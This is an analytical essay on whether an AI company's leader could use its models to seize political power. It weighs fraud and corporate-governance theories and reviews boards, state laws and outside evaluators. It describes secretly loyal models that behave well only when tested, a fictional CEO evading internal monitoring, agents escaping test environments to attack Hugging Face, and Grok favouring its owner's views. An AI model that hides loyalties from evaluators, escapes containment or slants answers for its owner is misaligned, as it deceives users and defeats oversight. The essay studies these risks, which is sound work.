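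Both companies restrict these models to keep them from criminals and hostile states, and an unrestricted release would probably be more dangerous. As a side effect, the companies' own staff may be able to use capabilities that most other people cannot. This is an early form of the exclusive access that worries Davidson and colleagues, though it is not fully exclusive while outside testers and selected customers also have access.

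Exclusive access would matter much more if one company pulled far ahead, and Cotra explains how a small lead could become a large one. Suppose a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival. At the 2024 pace, that lead equals three months of progress. If AI makes both companies ten times as fast, the rival is still three months behind, but the lead now equals two and a half years of progress at the 2024 pace. At METR's estimate of roughly double speed, it equals about six months.

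The company might then have systems that neither its competitors' AI nor ordinary institutions could resist. Cotra thinks such a company could also keep its best models for itself and use them to develop advanced weapons. She considers this plausible only if AI improves very quickly after it matches human researchers. METR found that Anthropic's progress still came mainly from people working with AI's help, but saw signs that AI's own contributions could soon matter more.

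### Grok and Elon Musk's opinions

The best-known case of an AI system favouring its owner involves Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, soon after the release of Grok 4, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When the programmer Simon Willison asked it to say in one word whether it supported Israel or Palestine, it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the conflict before answering. Willison found nothing in its written instructions telling it to do this. He guessed that Grok could identify Musk as xAI's owner and therefore looked up his views.

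xAI gave a similar explanation a few days later. It said that Grok reasoned that an AI has no opinions, and then looked for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could "align itself with the company". xAI changed the instructions to tell Grok to rely on its own analysis. This is the company's account of its own product, although it fits what Willison found.

The episode was far from a seizure of power. Grok consulted public posts in searches that users could see, and they noticed within days. Nobody has shown that Musk ordered it, and he gained no authority over anyone. But it does show that a system can favour its owner without being told to, which would make it hard to prove that a leader had built in a loyalty on purpose.

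Musk has influenced Grok's answers more directly too. In July 2025, after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, he apologised on X and promised to fix the answer. Grok then began to name low birth rates instead. In September, *The New York Times* reported that xAI's changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the political questions it tested. Musk made his dissatisfaction public, so this was an open bias, not a secret loyalty. An owner who adjusts a chatbot's politics is like a newspaper owner who changes the editorial line, except that readers usually know a newspaper's politics, while xAI advertises Grok as "truth-seeking".

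In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about other subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and said it would publish them from then on. If that account is correct, someone other than the leader was able to change the system for every user. In November 2025, Grok praised Musk extravagantly and ranked him above professional athletes for fitness. Musk said users had manipulated it with their questions.

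The problem may extend beyond xAI. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, report that some AI systems selectively play down controversies about the companies that created them. They compare this with the companies' published principles. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, its assistant must never steer users towards an agenda of its own, including by leaving out relevant facts. A tendency to protect a company's reputation could come from one-sided training material or a deliberate decision, and it is much narrower than a disposition to serve one person's interests.

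In November 2026, *MIT Professor Says After a Few Drinks, Anthropic Employees Start Talking* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, had told an interviewer that Anthropic researchers talk over drinks about overthrowing the US government. The claim is hearsay, and Tegmark named nobody and offered no record of the conversations, so it is weak evidence. He also said the researchers wanted an AI that no government controlled, which is a different aim from putting their chief executive in power.

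No publicly documented case, including those involving Grok, shows the leader of an AI company trying to seize power. This is only weak evidence that leaders would not try, because no AI system has yet been capable enough to give them a realistic chance.

### What stands in the way

Sceptics can point out that a leader would still need several things he does not control, including staff. Researchers set priorities, supervise agents and review code, and human review had become a bottleneck at Anthropic by mid-2026, according to The Decoder. Employees can also object in public or leave. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", which added to the pressure for a slowdown. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI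 companies*, thinks the companies fear such criticism because it makes it harder to hire and keep skilled people.

This obstacle is likely to weaken as AI improves. Anthropic has described a future in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. A leader would then have far fewer people to persuade, but each of the remaining 100 would know more and have more power to stop him.

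AI companies also depend on others for chips and money. Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing power from larger companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make the most advanced chips. The suppliers could cut off a customer who attacked the state, but only if they knew about the attack. Both AI companies also rely on investors to fund their growth. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* points out that no company earns as much as 1 percent of the world's income, while the largest national economy earns up to a quarter.

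Rivals also have similar models. In November 2026, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter *AI #195*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one broad index of capabilities and trailed it by three points on another. Cotra agrees that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years. While that lasts, a government threatened by one company's AI could use another's. She argues that this protection could disappear quickly once AI does most of the research, so the present balance is much weaker evidence about later risk than about today's.

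A leader would also need a government's permission, or a way to act without it, because laws forbid private armies and governments can withdraw contracts, seize assets and arrest people. Anthropic argues that even very fast AI could not bring elections forward from the dates a constitution sets, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. That would slow a leader who wanted to win office legally, but it would not stop one prepared to break the law.

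The East India Company shows that a company can rule a country when its home government tolerates it. It began as a trading company in 1600 and came to collect taxes, run courts and keep an army of about 260,000 men, roughly twice the size of Britain's. In the 1770s almost a quarter of the members of the House of Commons held its shares or received payments from it. The company had ruled large parts of India for about a century when Britain took over its territory and army after the Indian uprising of 1857. Its power depended on human soldiers, however, and many of those in Bengal had joined the uprising.

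*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a pseudonymous essay on the forum LessWrong, rates the danger from company leaders below the danger from politicians, mainly because company leaders would have to get past a government. The essay puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent. Routes that involve only a company leader make up about 8 percentage points of this, and most of the rest involve a head of government. The estimates are conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and reliably doing what its controllers intend. They also rest largely on the writer's guesses, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages.

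One of the two largest routes in that ranking is for a democratic head of government to join forces with a leading AI company. A reader of Cotra's essay made the related point that governments are more likely to take over AI companies, partly or fully, than to be overthrown by them. In either case, the government would no longer be an obstacle, as it would be to a company acting alone. The company's leader might then supply the models without holding the power himself, or might be forced to hand them over.

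## Whether using an AI company to gain power fits the model

Suppose the leader of an AI company makes its models secretly loyal to him, sells them to governments and businesses, and then uses them to gain control of a state. The table compares this invented case with a looted thrift to test whether looting or control fraud also covers the pursuit of power.

| Element | Looted thrift | Invented AI company | Fit |
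|---|---|---|---|
| Someone in control | Owner or chief executive | Founder or chief executive | Good |
| Seemingly legitimate entity | Insured lender with audited accounts | Company with working products | Good |
| Deceit | False profits | False claims about whom the model serves | Good if the loyalty is secret |
| Diversion | Depositors' money goes to the owner | Models and computing power serve the leader | Partial |
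| Captured safeguards | Auditors, appraisers, regulators | Staff, monitoring systems, outside testers | Good |
| Losses borne by others | Deposit insurer and taxpayers | Citizens, customers, rivals | Good, though the losses are not mainly financial |
| Firm left to fail | Yes | No, the leader needs it | Poor |

### Control and the appearance of legitimacy

A leader can control a company even when other people have the legal power to dismiss him. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within days. All but one of the original directors then left, according to Fried and Reiter's *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026).

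An AI company also looks legitimate, and in most respects it is. Its products would work, whereas the profits a looted thrift reported were fictitious, so the company would be a better shield against suspicion. *AI Integrity* warns that executives may face "unprecedented temptation or pressure" to subvert very capable AI systems, and cites Theranos, Volkswagen and Enron as precedents.

These cases support the warning to different degrees. Enron is the closest to control fraud, because its executives profited from false accounts. Theranos deceived investors about blood-testing machines that did not work as claimed. Volkswagen's cheating was more like ordinary corporate crime, because it helped the company sell cars, but its method is the most relevant. Its software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, and a secretly loyal model would likewise have to behave well whenever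 anyone tested it. The cases show that executives will deceive people for money or sales, but not that they would try to take over a state.

### Whom the leader deceives

In *When Fragile Become Friable*, Black (2007) calls deceit the defining element of fraud, in which the criminal "creates and then betrays trust". In the invented case, the leader deceives his customers by selling them a model that is supposed to work for them but actually works for him.

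American law might already treat this as fraud. In *Kousisis v. United States*, which the appeals court relied on in the FTX case, a contractor did satisfactory repair and painting work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station but lied about meeting a contract requirement to buy supplies from a disadvantaged business. The Supreme Court held that this could be wire fraud even if the state got the work it paid for. By the same reasoning, a company might defraud a government by selling it a secretly loyal model, even if the model did its job well.

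Deceit is harder to find when a founder acts openly. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, and the company discloses this to investors. If a founder in that position publicly instructed his company's models to promote his opinions, the other shareholders could not claim he had misled them about who was in charge.

A leader who kept the best model for his company might not have to lie to anyone either. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that AI systems kept for internal use could give companies advanced cyberweapons and intelligence analysis without the democratic checks that apply to states. It also describes how a company could gain power unintentionally, as governments come to depend on its AI for critical operations. Power gained this way could be just as dangerous, but it would not be control fraud, because nobody would have set out to deceive.

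A company's promises may also entitle people outside it to honesty. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Weiss (2026) describes a public letter from April 2025 in which AI researchers and legal and financial experts, including at least three Nobel laureates, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to block a planned restructuring of the company. They feared it would remove most of the safeguards for that purpose. The letter's title, *Not for Private Gain*, suggests they were thinking mainly of profit, but a leader who used OpenAI's models for his own political ends would break the same promise, even if its shareholders approved.

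### What the leader takes, and who loses

When a thrift owner diverts $5 million, the thrift no longer has the money. An AI company can easily copy a model, so a leader who has a copy working for him uses some of the company's computing power, but the company can still sell the model. If the model is secretly loyal to him, nothing has to leave the company.

His capture of the safeguards would be more familiar, since it is close to what Black describes in thrifts. Alex Kastner imagined such a case in AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from October 2025. The leader uses his authority to get around the company's monitoring systems, which staff designed mainly to catch spies and hackers. The few employees whose help he needs think they are helping with a security investigation. Because the scenario is fiction, it shows only that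 the same method could work in an AI company.

As in looting, other people would bear most of the losses, but they would be citizens who lost their say in government rather than creditors who lost money. No insurer could compensate them. But Black does not limit the harm to money. According to ProMarket's short biography, *William K. Black*, control frauds also "kill and maim thousands".

The strongest objection to the comparison is that a leader seeking power would want his company to thrive, with the best researchers, the most computing power and as many dependent customers as possible. *Economic Ideology and the Rise of the Firm as a Criminal Enterprise*, by contrast, describes chief executives who disguise losses and lay off needed workers to raise the share price at the expense of the company's long-term viability. In Black's theory the company is both a perpetrator and a victim, but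 an AI company used to gain power might be only a perpetrator.

Shareholders would still bear a risk they had not agreed to. Suppose their shares are worth $100 billion, and an attempt to seize power has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, which would make the shares worthless. The expected loss is $10 billion, so shareholders come out ahead only if success would raise the value of their shares by more than about 11 percent. It could, because a leader who controlled a government could use it to favour his company. In Kastner's scenario, the government effectively shuts down the company's American rivals and gives the company their computing power.

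### Why a valuable company is a poor target for looting

In Akerlof and Romer's model, an owner loots when he can take out more than the firm is worth. Investors value the leading AI companies at hundreds of billions of dollars, mainly because they expect large profits in later years. A leader cannot pay himself those profits now. Inflated pay, loans and side deals might bring him a few billion dollars, but if he owned shares worth $50 billion, he would lose much more than he took. He could also raise cash legally by selling some of his shares. Looting for money therefore makes little sense while the company is worth so much.

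This argument depends on the company's true value, which the market may misjudge. If insiders know that the AI works less well than investors think, they can sell overpriced shares and leave the buyers with the losses, much as looters leave losses to creditors. A government guarantee would also make looting more attractive. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might back loans for AI infrastructure, and the company disowned the idea after criticism.

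Neither exception matters much to a leader who wants power. A looter has to choose between keeping a valuable firm and emptying it, but a leader seeking power can use the firm without emptying it. A more valuable company usually has better models and more customers who depend on them, so the success that makes it a poor target for looting also makes it more useful for gaining power.

### The threshold when the prize is power

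With only a small change, Akerlof and Romer's comparison covers such a leader. Let S be what he has if he stays honest, including his shares, position and reputation. Let B be the value he puts on the power he could gain, and d his chance of getting caught. If he gets caught, he loses S and also faces a penalty K, such as prison.

If he succeeds, he has S + B. If he is caught, he has −K. Trying to gain power therefore pays, on average, when

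(1 − d)(S + B) − dK > S.

Rearranged, this becomes

B > d(S + K)/(1 − d).

Suppose S is 100 and K is 20, in whatever units the leader uses to compare money, freedom and power. If he has an even chance of being caught, the attempt is worthwhile to him only if he values power at more than 120. If the chance is one in ten, the threshold falls to about 13.

| Chance of being caught (d) | Smallest B at which trying pays, if S = 100 | Smallest B, if S = 1,000 |
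|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.2 | 10.3 |
| 10 percent | 13.3 | 113 |
| 25 percent | 40 | 340 |
| 50 percent | 120 | 1,020 |
| 90 percent | 1,080 | 9,180 |

The last column shows that a more valuable stake deters the leader if the power on offer stays the same. But that power would probably grow with the company. Suppose he always values it at 12 percent of his stake. With a stake of 100, he values the power at 12, below the threshold of 13.3, so he stays honest. With a stake of 1,000, he values it at 120, above the threshold of 113, so the attempt is worthwhile for him. The penalty deters him less because it stays at 20 while his stake and the value he places on the power grow tenfold.

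The chance of being caught matters most. Increasing it from 10 to 20 percent raises the threshold from about 13 to 30. Replacing human accomplices with AI would probably reduce the chance of being caught.

S is hard to measure even for a real person. Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. For a leader in that position, S would consist mostly of his job and reputation, and an outsider cannot put a dollar value on either.

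### What the formula leaves out

The formula has no term for conscience. Many people do not commit crimes that they could profit from and would probably get away with. Giving them a low or even negative B would allow for this, but then the formula would no longer explain their honesty. The thrift evidence cannot show how common such people are.

Black draws on neutralisation theory, a branch of criminology that studies how offenders overcome their own moral objections. Schneier on Security quotes his view that fraud is more common where people can do this easily. The leader of an AI company may have an unusually good excuse, since he can tell himself that he is protecting humanity. Kastner's fictional chief executive wants a good future for everyone and also likes being in control, so his better and worse motives lead him to the same actions.

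Employees who joined a company for its mission may refuse to help a leader who betrays it, which would raise his chance of being caught. But they may knowingly help him if they believe he is the right person to carry out the mission.

The formula assumes that an honest leader keeps all of S, so fear of a rival could also change the calculation. In an email that became public in a lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote that Musk feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, could create an "AGI dictatorship". Sutskever said he and his colleagues shared this fear. He also argued against a structure that would let Musk become a dictator.

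Suppose a leader thinks a rival may well take over if he does nothing, which lowers the value of staying honest from 100 to 80. If he has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, and being caught leaves him with −20, an attempt to gain power is worth 88 to him (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 20), even if he puts no value on the power itself. Since 88 is more than 80, he would make the attempt purely to protect what he has. In Kastner's scenario, the threat comes from the government, which the chief executive expects to take control of his company. This resembles Black's reactive fraud, except that the company is doing well.

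The formula also assumes that a leader who avoids being caught gets what he wants. But his AI might appear loyal and later turn on him, and Kastner points out that a loyal AI and a disloyal one would look the same from outside. Suppose he has a 10 percent chance of being caught and, if he isn't, an even chance that the AI betrays him and he loses his stake. His chance of success is then 45 percent, and the threshold rises from about 13 to 127. For anyone who understands the technology, the risk of betrayal may be a stronger deterrent than prison.

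Kastner's colleagues at the AI Futures Project guessed that the chance of a chief executive becoming dictator through AI was 2 to 20 percent, assuming that AI systems did not take over themselves. They did not derive the range from past cases. Kastner also assumes that the chief executive is power-hungry and lets readers decide how doubtful that is.

### Private benefits of control

In corporate finance, private benefits of control are gains that go to whoever controls a firm and that its other owners do not share. The firm does not have to fail for the controller to get them.

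Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart used private benefits in a 1980 model of takeovers. Suppose a company's shares trade at $10 and a buyer could raise their value to $15 by running it better. A small shareholder who expects him to succeed will not sell for less than $15. If the buyer pays $15 he gains nothing, so he will attempt the takeover only if control gives him something other shareholders do not get. Private benefits can therefore help everyone by giving him a reason to take over the company and improve it.

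*Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) used 412 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries between 1990 and 2000 to estimate how much these benefits are worth. It compared the price per share that the buyer paid with the market price after the sale became public. For example, if a buyer pays $13 a share for 30 percent of a company and the shares then trade at $10, the buyer has paid 30 percent extra on 30 percent of the company, so control is worth 9 percent of the company's value.

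On average, control was worth 14 percent of a firm's equity, ranging from −4 percent in Japan to 65 percent in Brazil. The value can be negative because control also has costs, such as damage to the owner's reputation if the firm does badly. The version published two years later, *Private benefits of control* (Dyck and Zingales 2004), used 393 sales and found the same average.

This account fits a power-seeking leader better than looting does in one respect, because he could gain while his company and its shareholders prospered, and he might not have to deceive them. Dyck and Zingales, however, doubt that anyone pays millions for the "pure pleasure of command" and think most private benefits come from favourable deals and inside information. That is reasonable for an ordinary company, but control of a company that could influence a state might be worth much more, because it would bring real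 authority over other people.

The 14 percent average is therefore a poor guide to B. It comes from ordinary firms and measures what buyers would pay for all the advantages of control. It is also a share of the whole company, while S is what the leader himself has at stake.

Their findings on what limits private benefits are more useful. Private benefits were smaller where small shareholders had strong legal protection and where competition, newspaper circulation and tax compliance were high. Newspaper circulation and tax compliance seemed to matter most. They caution, however, that these conditions tend to occur together, which makes their effects hard to separate. They think tax enforcement helps because the tax authority, like a small shareholder, wants to know what a company really earns. Tax enforcement would do little to reveal a model's hidden loyalty, which does not appear as income,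 but newspapers and competitors would have a better chance of discovering it.

The theory of private benefits also leaves out most of the harm. It is about how a controller and the other shareholders divide a firm's value, but the main victims of a seizure of power would be people who never owned a share.

### Tunnelling

In a 2000 article, the economists Simon Johnson, Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer popularised the word "tunnelling" for moving assets or profits out of a company to benefit its controlling shareholder. He might sell the company's property cheaply to another business he owns, have the company guarantee his loans, or have it issue new shares that shrink everyone else's stake. The economists stressed that much of this is legal, even in countries with good courts. In a French case they describe, the family that controlled a company set up another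 firm, which built a warehouse and rented it to the company, and the small shareholders sued and lost.

Tunnelling differs from looting in that the company often survives. Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, in *Propping and Tunneling*, found that controllers sometimes put their own money into a struggling firm. A controller may do this because he expects to take more out later, which would also explain why a power-seeking leader might invest heavily in his company. An early draft, *Propping and Tunnelling* (2003), notes that business groups typically raise money from outside investors through at least one company and keep some valuable assets in private ones.

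A dispute over Musk's companies shows how this could happen with AI. In 2024 Tesla shareholders sued him for founding xAI, alleging that he had diverted staff, AI chips and a business opportunity to a company in which they had no share. Musk has said Tesla had nowhere to install the chips. The allegations concern money and missed opportunities rather than political power.

Small shareholders may find it harder to bring such cases. Texas, where Musk has moved Tesla and SpaceX, now lets companies bar shareholders from suing insiders unless they hold a very large stake, according to Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group. Dyck and Zingales would expect this weaker protection to increase private benefits.

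A leader could tunnel by giving his private company exclusive use of the AI company's best model. Tunneling fits less well if he makes the model secretly loyal to him, since the AI company still has the model. The concept also does not account for the people who would lose their political rights.

### Control fraud by heads of state

Black defines control fraud as a crime by a head of state or chief executive who uses the nation or company as a "weapon". Including nations helps the comparison, because a country can be plundered by its ruler without going bankrupt or disappearing. Black expects widespread control fraud to produce economic stagnation as well as collapse.

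Ferdinand Marcos, who ruled the Philippines, stole an estimated $5 billion to $10 billion from his country, according to figures cited by Transparency International, an anti-corruption organisation. The constitution limited him to two terms, and his second was due to end in 1973. In 1972 he declared martial law, jailed opponents and closed newspapers, and he stayed in office until 1986. He disabled the state's safeguards much as the chief executives Black describes disable a firm's, which let him keep both his power and the money.

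Marcos already controlled a government, whereas the leader of an AI company would have to gain control of one. Black's theory barely covers that step. The thrift owners he studied used political influence to protect themselves and did not appear to want to run the country. An extract from Black's book in the Texas Observer (2005) describes how they blocked any chance of a second term for Edwin Gray, the regulator who had limited their growth.

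AI companies meet only some of the conditions that Black thinks encourage control fraud. The leading companies are growing quickly, and a model's loyalties are harder to check than the value of a half-built office. But training a leading model is extremely expensive, so new companies can't easily enter the market, and executive pay would matter less to someone who wanted power.

A version of his list published by Naked Capitalism (2013) adds the belief that control fraud cannot do serious damage. People who dismiss the idea of a company leader seizing power might be accused of a similar belief, but they have better arguments than simple disbelief, such as the strength of rival companies.

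### Whether anyone has applied these models to AI companies

No published study seems to apply looting, tunnelling, private benefits of control or control fraud to an AI company leader who seeks political power. *AI Integrity* comes closest, with a passing comparison to Enron, Theranos and Volkswagen.

Legal scholars have studied the companies for other reasons. Fried and Reiter study conflicts between investors and the people a company appoints to protect its mission. Their main example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice-cream maker that Unilever bought in 2000, leaving an independent board to protect its social mission. In 2021 the board announced, over Unilever's objections, that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute, and in 2022 it gave the licensee what it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The board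 had harmed investors and achieved the opposite of what it wanted.

Fried and Reiter call such guardians "agents without principals" because they answer only to themselves. A chief executive who could defeat any attempt to remove him would be in a similar position. But the Ben & Jerry's directors acted on a political conviction, and neither looting nor control fraud describes someone who misuses a company for a cause he believes in. Neither would describe a leader who sought power for a sincere mission.

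A chapter of *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey in the *Harvard Law Review*, makes the more common prediction that OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards maximising profit because their stakeholders' power is unconstrained. Fried and Reiter note that these stakeholders include employees paid in shares, who may care more about profit than about the mission. Such employees would have good reason to oppose a leader whose ambitions put their shares at risk, but less reason if they expected the leader's success to raise the value of those shares.

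## Who can check the leader of an AI company

On 17 November 2023 four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary, so the directors did not answer to shareholders and had a clear legal right to act. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees sided with him and signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had promised them jobs. Many of them were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion and might have fallen through without Altman. He was back as chief executive by 22 November.

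The thrift cases suggest four questions about anyone whose job is to check a chief executive: who appoints them, who pays them, who can remove them and what they can see. OpenAI's outside directors held no shares, and Altman could not remove them on his own, but they depended on him for information. Helen Toner, one of them, later said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. The directors gave the staff no detailed reasons for dismissing him, so the staff had little evidence to weigh against their loyalty to him and their shares.

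A law firm hired by the new board concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal and that Altman's conduct did not require it. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't judge whether the directors were right. Either way, their legal power to dismiss him was of little use once the staff and the main investor took his side. Directors who caught a leader using the company to gain political power would quickly need evidence strong enough to change employees' minds.

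### OpenAI after its restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company whose directors may also pursue a stated public purpose. The nonprofit kept about a quarter of the shares and the sole power to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), written by lawyers at two advocacy groups, assesses each concession and describes the restructuring as a major loss for the public. On safety and security decisions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can demand safeguards or halt the release of a model. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay and that nobody had pushed back.

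In September 2026, Altman and every other director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter were also directors of the company. The nonprofit's directors have the power to remove the company's directors, but to do so they would have to vote against themselves or their colleagues. OpenAI had agreed to name a second nonprofit-only director by late October but had not yet done so. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026 run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

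The safety committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff who help them oversee the company. They depend largely on the managers they oversee for information. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the recommendations of an internal safety group, and the committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew that agents had been escaping their test environments before they attacked Hugging Face. Some employees had noticed signs of trouble weeks before the attack. The committee would be even less likely to learn of a project that the chief executive was trying to hide.

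Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and provided much of its early money, sued its leaders, claiming that Altman and others had betrayed a charity for private gain. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge accepted the finding, so the court never decided whether anyone had betrayed the mission. The trial did put OpenAI's directors under oath. Bret Taylor, who chairs the boards of both the nonprofit and the company, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". That description is odd, because the nonprofit's main remaining power is to oversee the company's safety decisions. Musk owns a competitor and had his own reasons to sue, but rivals are among the few outsiders with both the motive and the money to force a company to disclose its records.

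### Anthropic's trust and the companies with a controlling founder

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets its trustees elect some of the company's directors. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose their own successors. Directors they elected have made up a majority of the board since spring 2026, and could in principle dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, against the wishes of shareholders. But Anthropic picked the original trustees, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust has never faced a dispute like the one at OpenAI, and Anthropic's staff might side with a founder, as OpenAI's did.

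A founder who controls the votes can choose the people who check him. Mark Zuckerberg has about 61 percent of the votes at Meta with about 13 percent of its shares, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. Musk's xAI has belonged to SpaceX since February 2026. SpaceX disclosed that year, as it prepared to sell shares to the public, that Musk held about 85 percent of its votes. Directors at either company can object, resign or alert the authorities, but the founder has enough votes to replace them.

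### What state law would reveal

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use only internally, which are the ones a leader could most easily misuse.

The law's definition of catastrophic risk limits what those reports would reveal about him. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A model secretly loyal to a chief executive could help him gain power without doing any of these things. It would be working under close human direction and would not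 have escaped the control of the person who runs the developer.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to comply with SB 53, lists cybersecurity, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control among its key risks. If a leader used a model to manipulate voters, that might count as harmful manipulation, but the staff who apply the framework work for him.

SB 53 also bars developers from retaliating against employees who report dangers to the authorities, but only those whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. An engineer who noticed that computing power was going to an unexplained project might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reports a suspected crime to a government agency, so it would help if the project amounted to fraud.

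One provision covers wrongdoing by a company's leaders. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting channel and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter, but they can withhold a report from any officer or director accused in it. The people who run the channel still work for the accused. OpenAI says its compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and all of those teams ultimately answer to the chief executive. Employees also have the right to report to government agencies, including California's attorney general.

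AIWI, which advises AI insiders, warns that raising a concern internally may increase the risk of retaliation. It cites research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90 percent of retaliation cases under federal law. That figure does not show that internal reporting is riskier, since most people who report wrongdoing probably tell their employer first.

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 is more directly relevant. The company dismissed three employees for what it said were violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. If he is right, that would matter beyond this case, because prosecutions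 like the FTX one rely on insiders who talk.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, which he called one of 80 known incidents. He alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards, and he wants a judge to order it to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified.

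Although the suit is about accidents, Bonta is a stronger check than any director. Voters choose him, the state pays him, and OpenAI cannot remove him. A lawsuit lets him demand documents, and the restructuring agreements entitle him to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense. But he did not sue until four months after the attack, and much of what he cites comes from OpenAI's own disclosures, which a leader hiding his own misconduct would not have made.

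Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. An audit that compares what a company did with what it promised can reveal misuse by the leader only if the company has made a promise about such misuse.

California's SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified developers would gain a defence against some lawsuits. Developers could then look for the most lenient certifier, much as borrowers in Texas looked for friendly appraisers, unless the attorney general withdrew approval from lax ones. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, addresses that danger by creating a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. Neither bill was written to check a company's leader, though a register would make it harder for him to hire an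 auditor with a record of favouring clients.

### The White House accord

The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It commits each company to internal controls on its models, an internal team that tests those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the results. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and names no auditors.

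According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed in early December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and they aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by the same day. The controls are supposed to ensure that models do not reach digital systems "in unexpected ways". That wording fits the Hugging Face attack well, but it would not cover a model that did exactly what the chief executive told it to do. At Meta or SpaceX, the founder's votes also decide who sits on the board from which the committee is drawn.

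### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

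Ten days later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, the non-profit that had already studied its internal data. Six METR staff have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. Newer evaluators have tighter terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

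OpenAI's terms, announced on 16 November, are more restrictive. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months, and Transluce will have six weeks. OpenAI decides which employees Apollo can interview. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, and none of the four organisations can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

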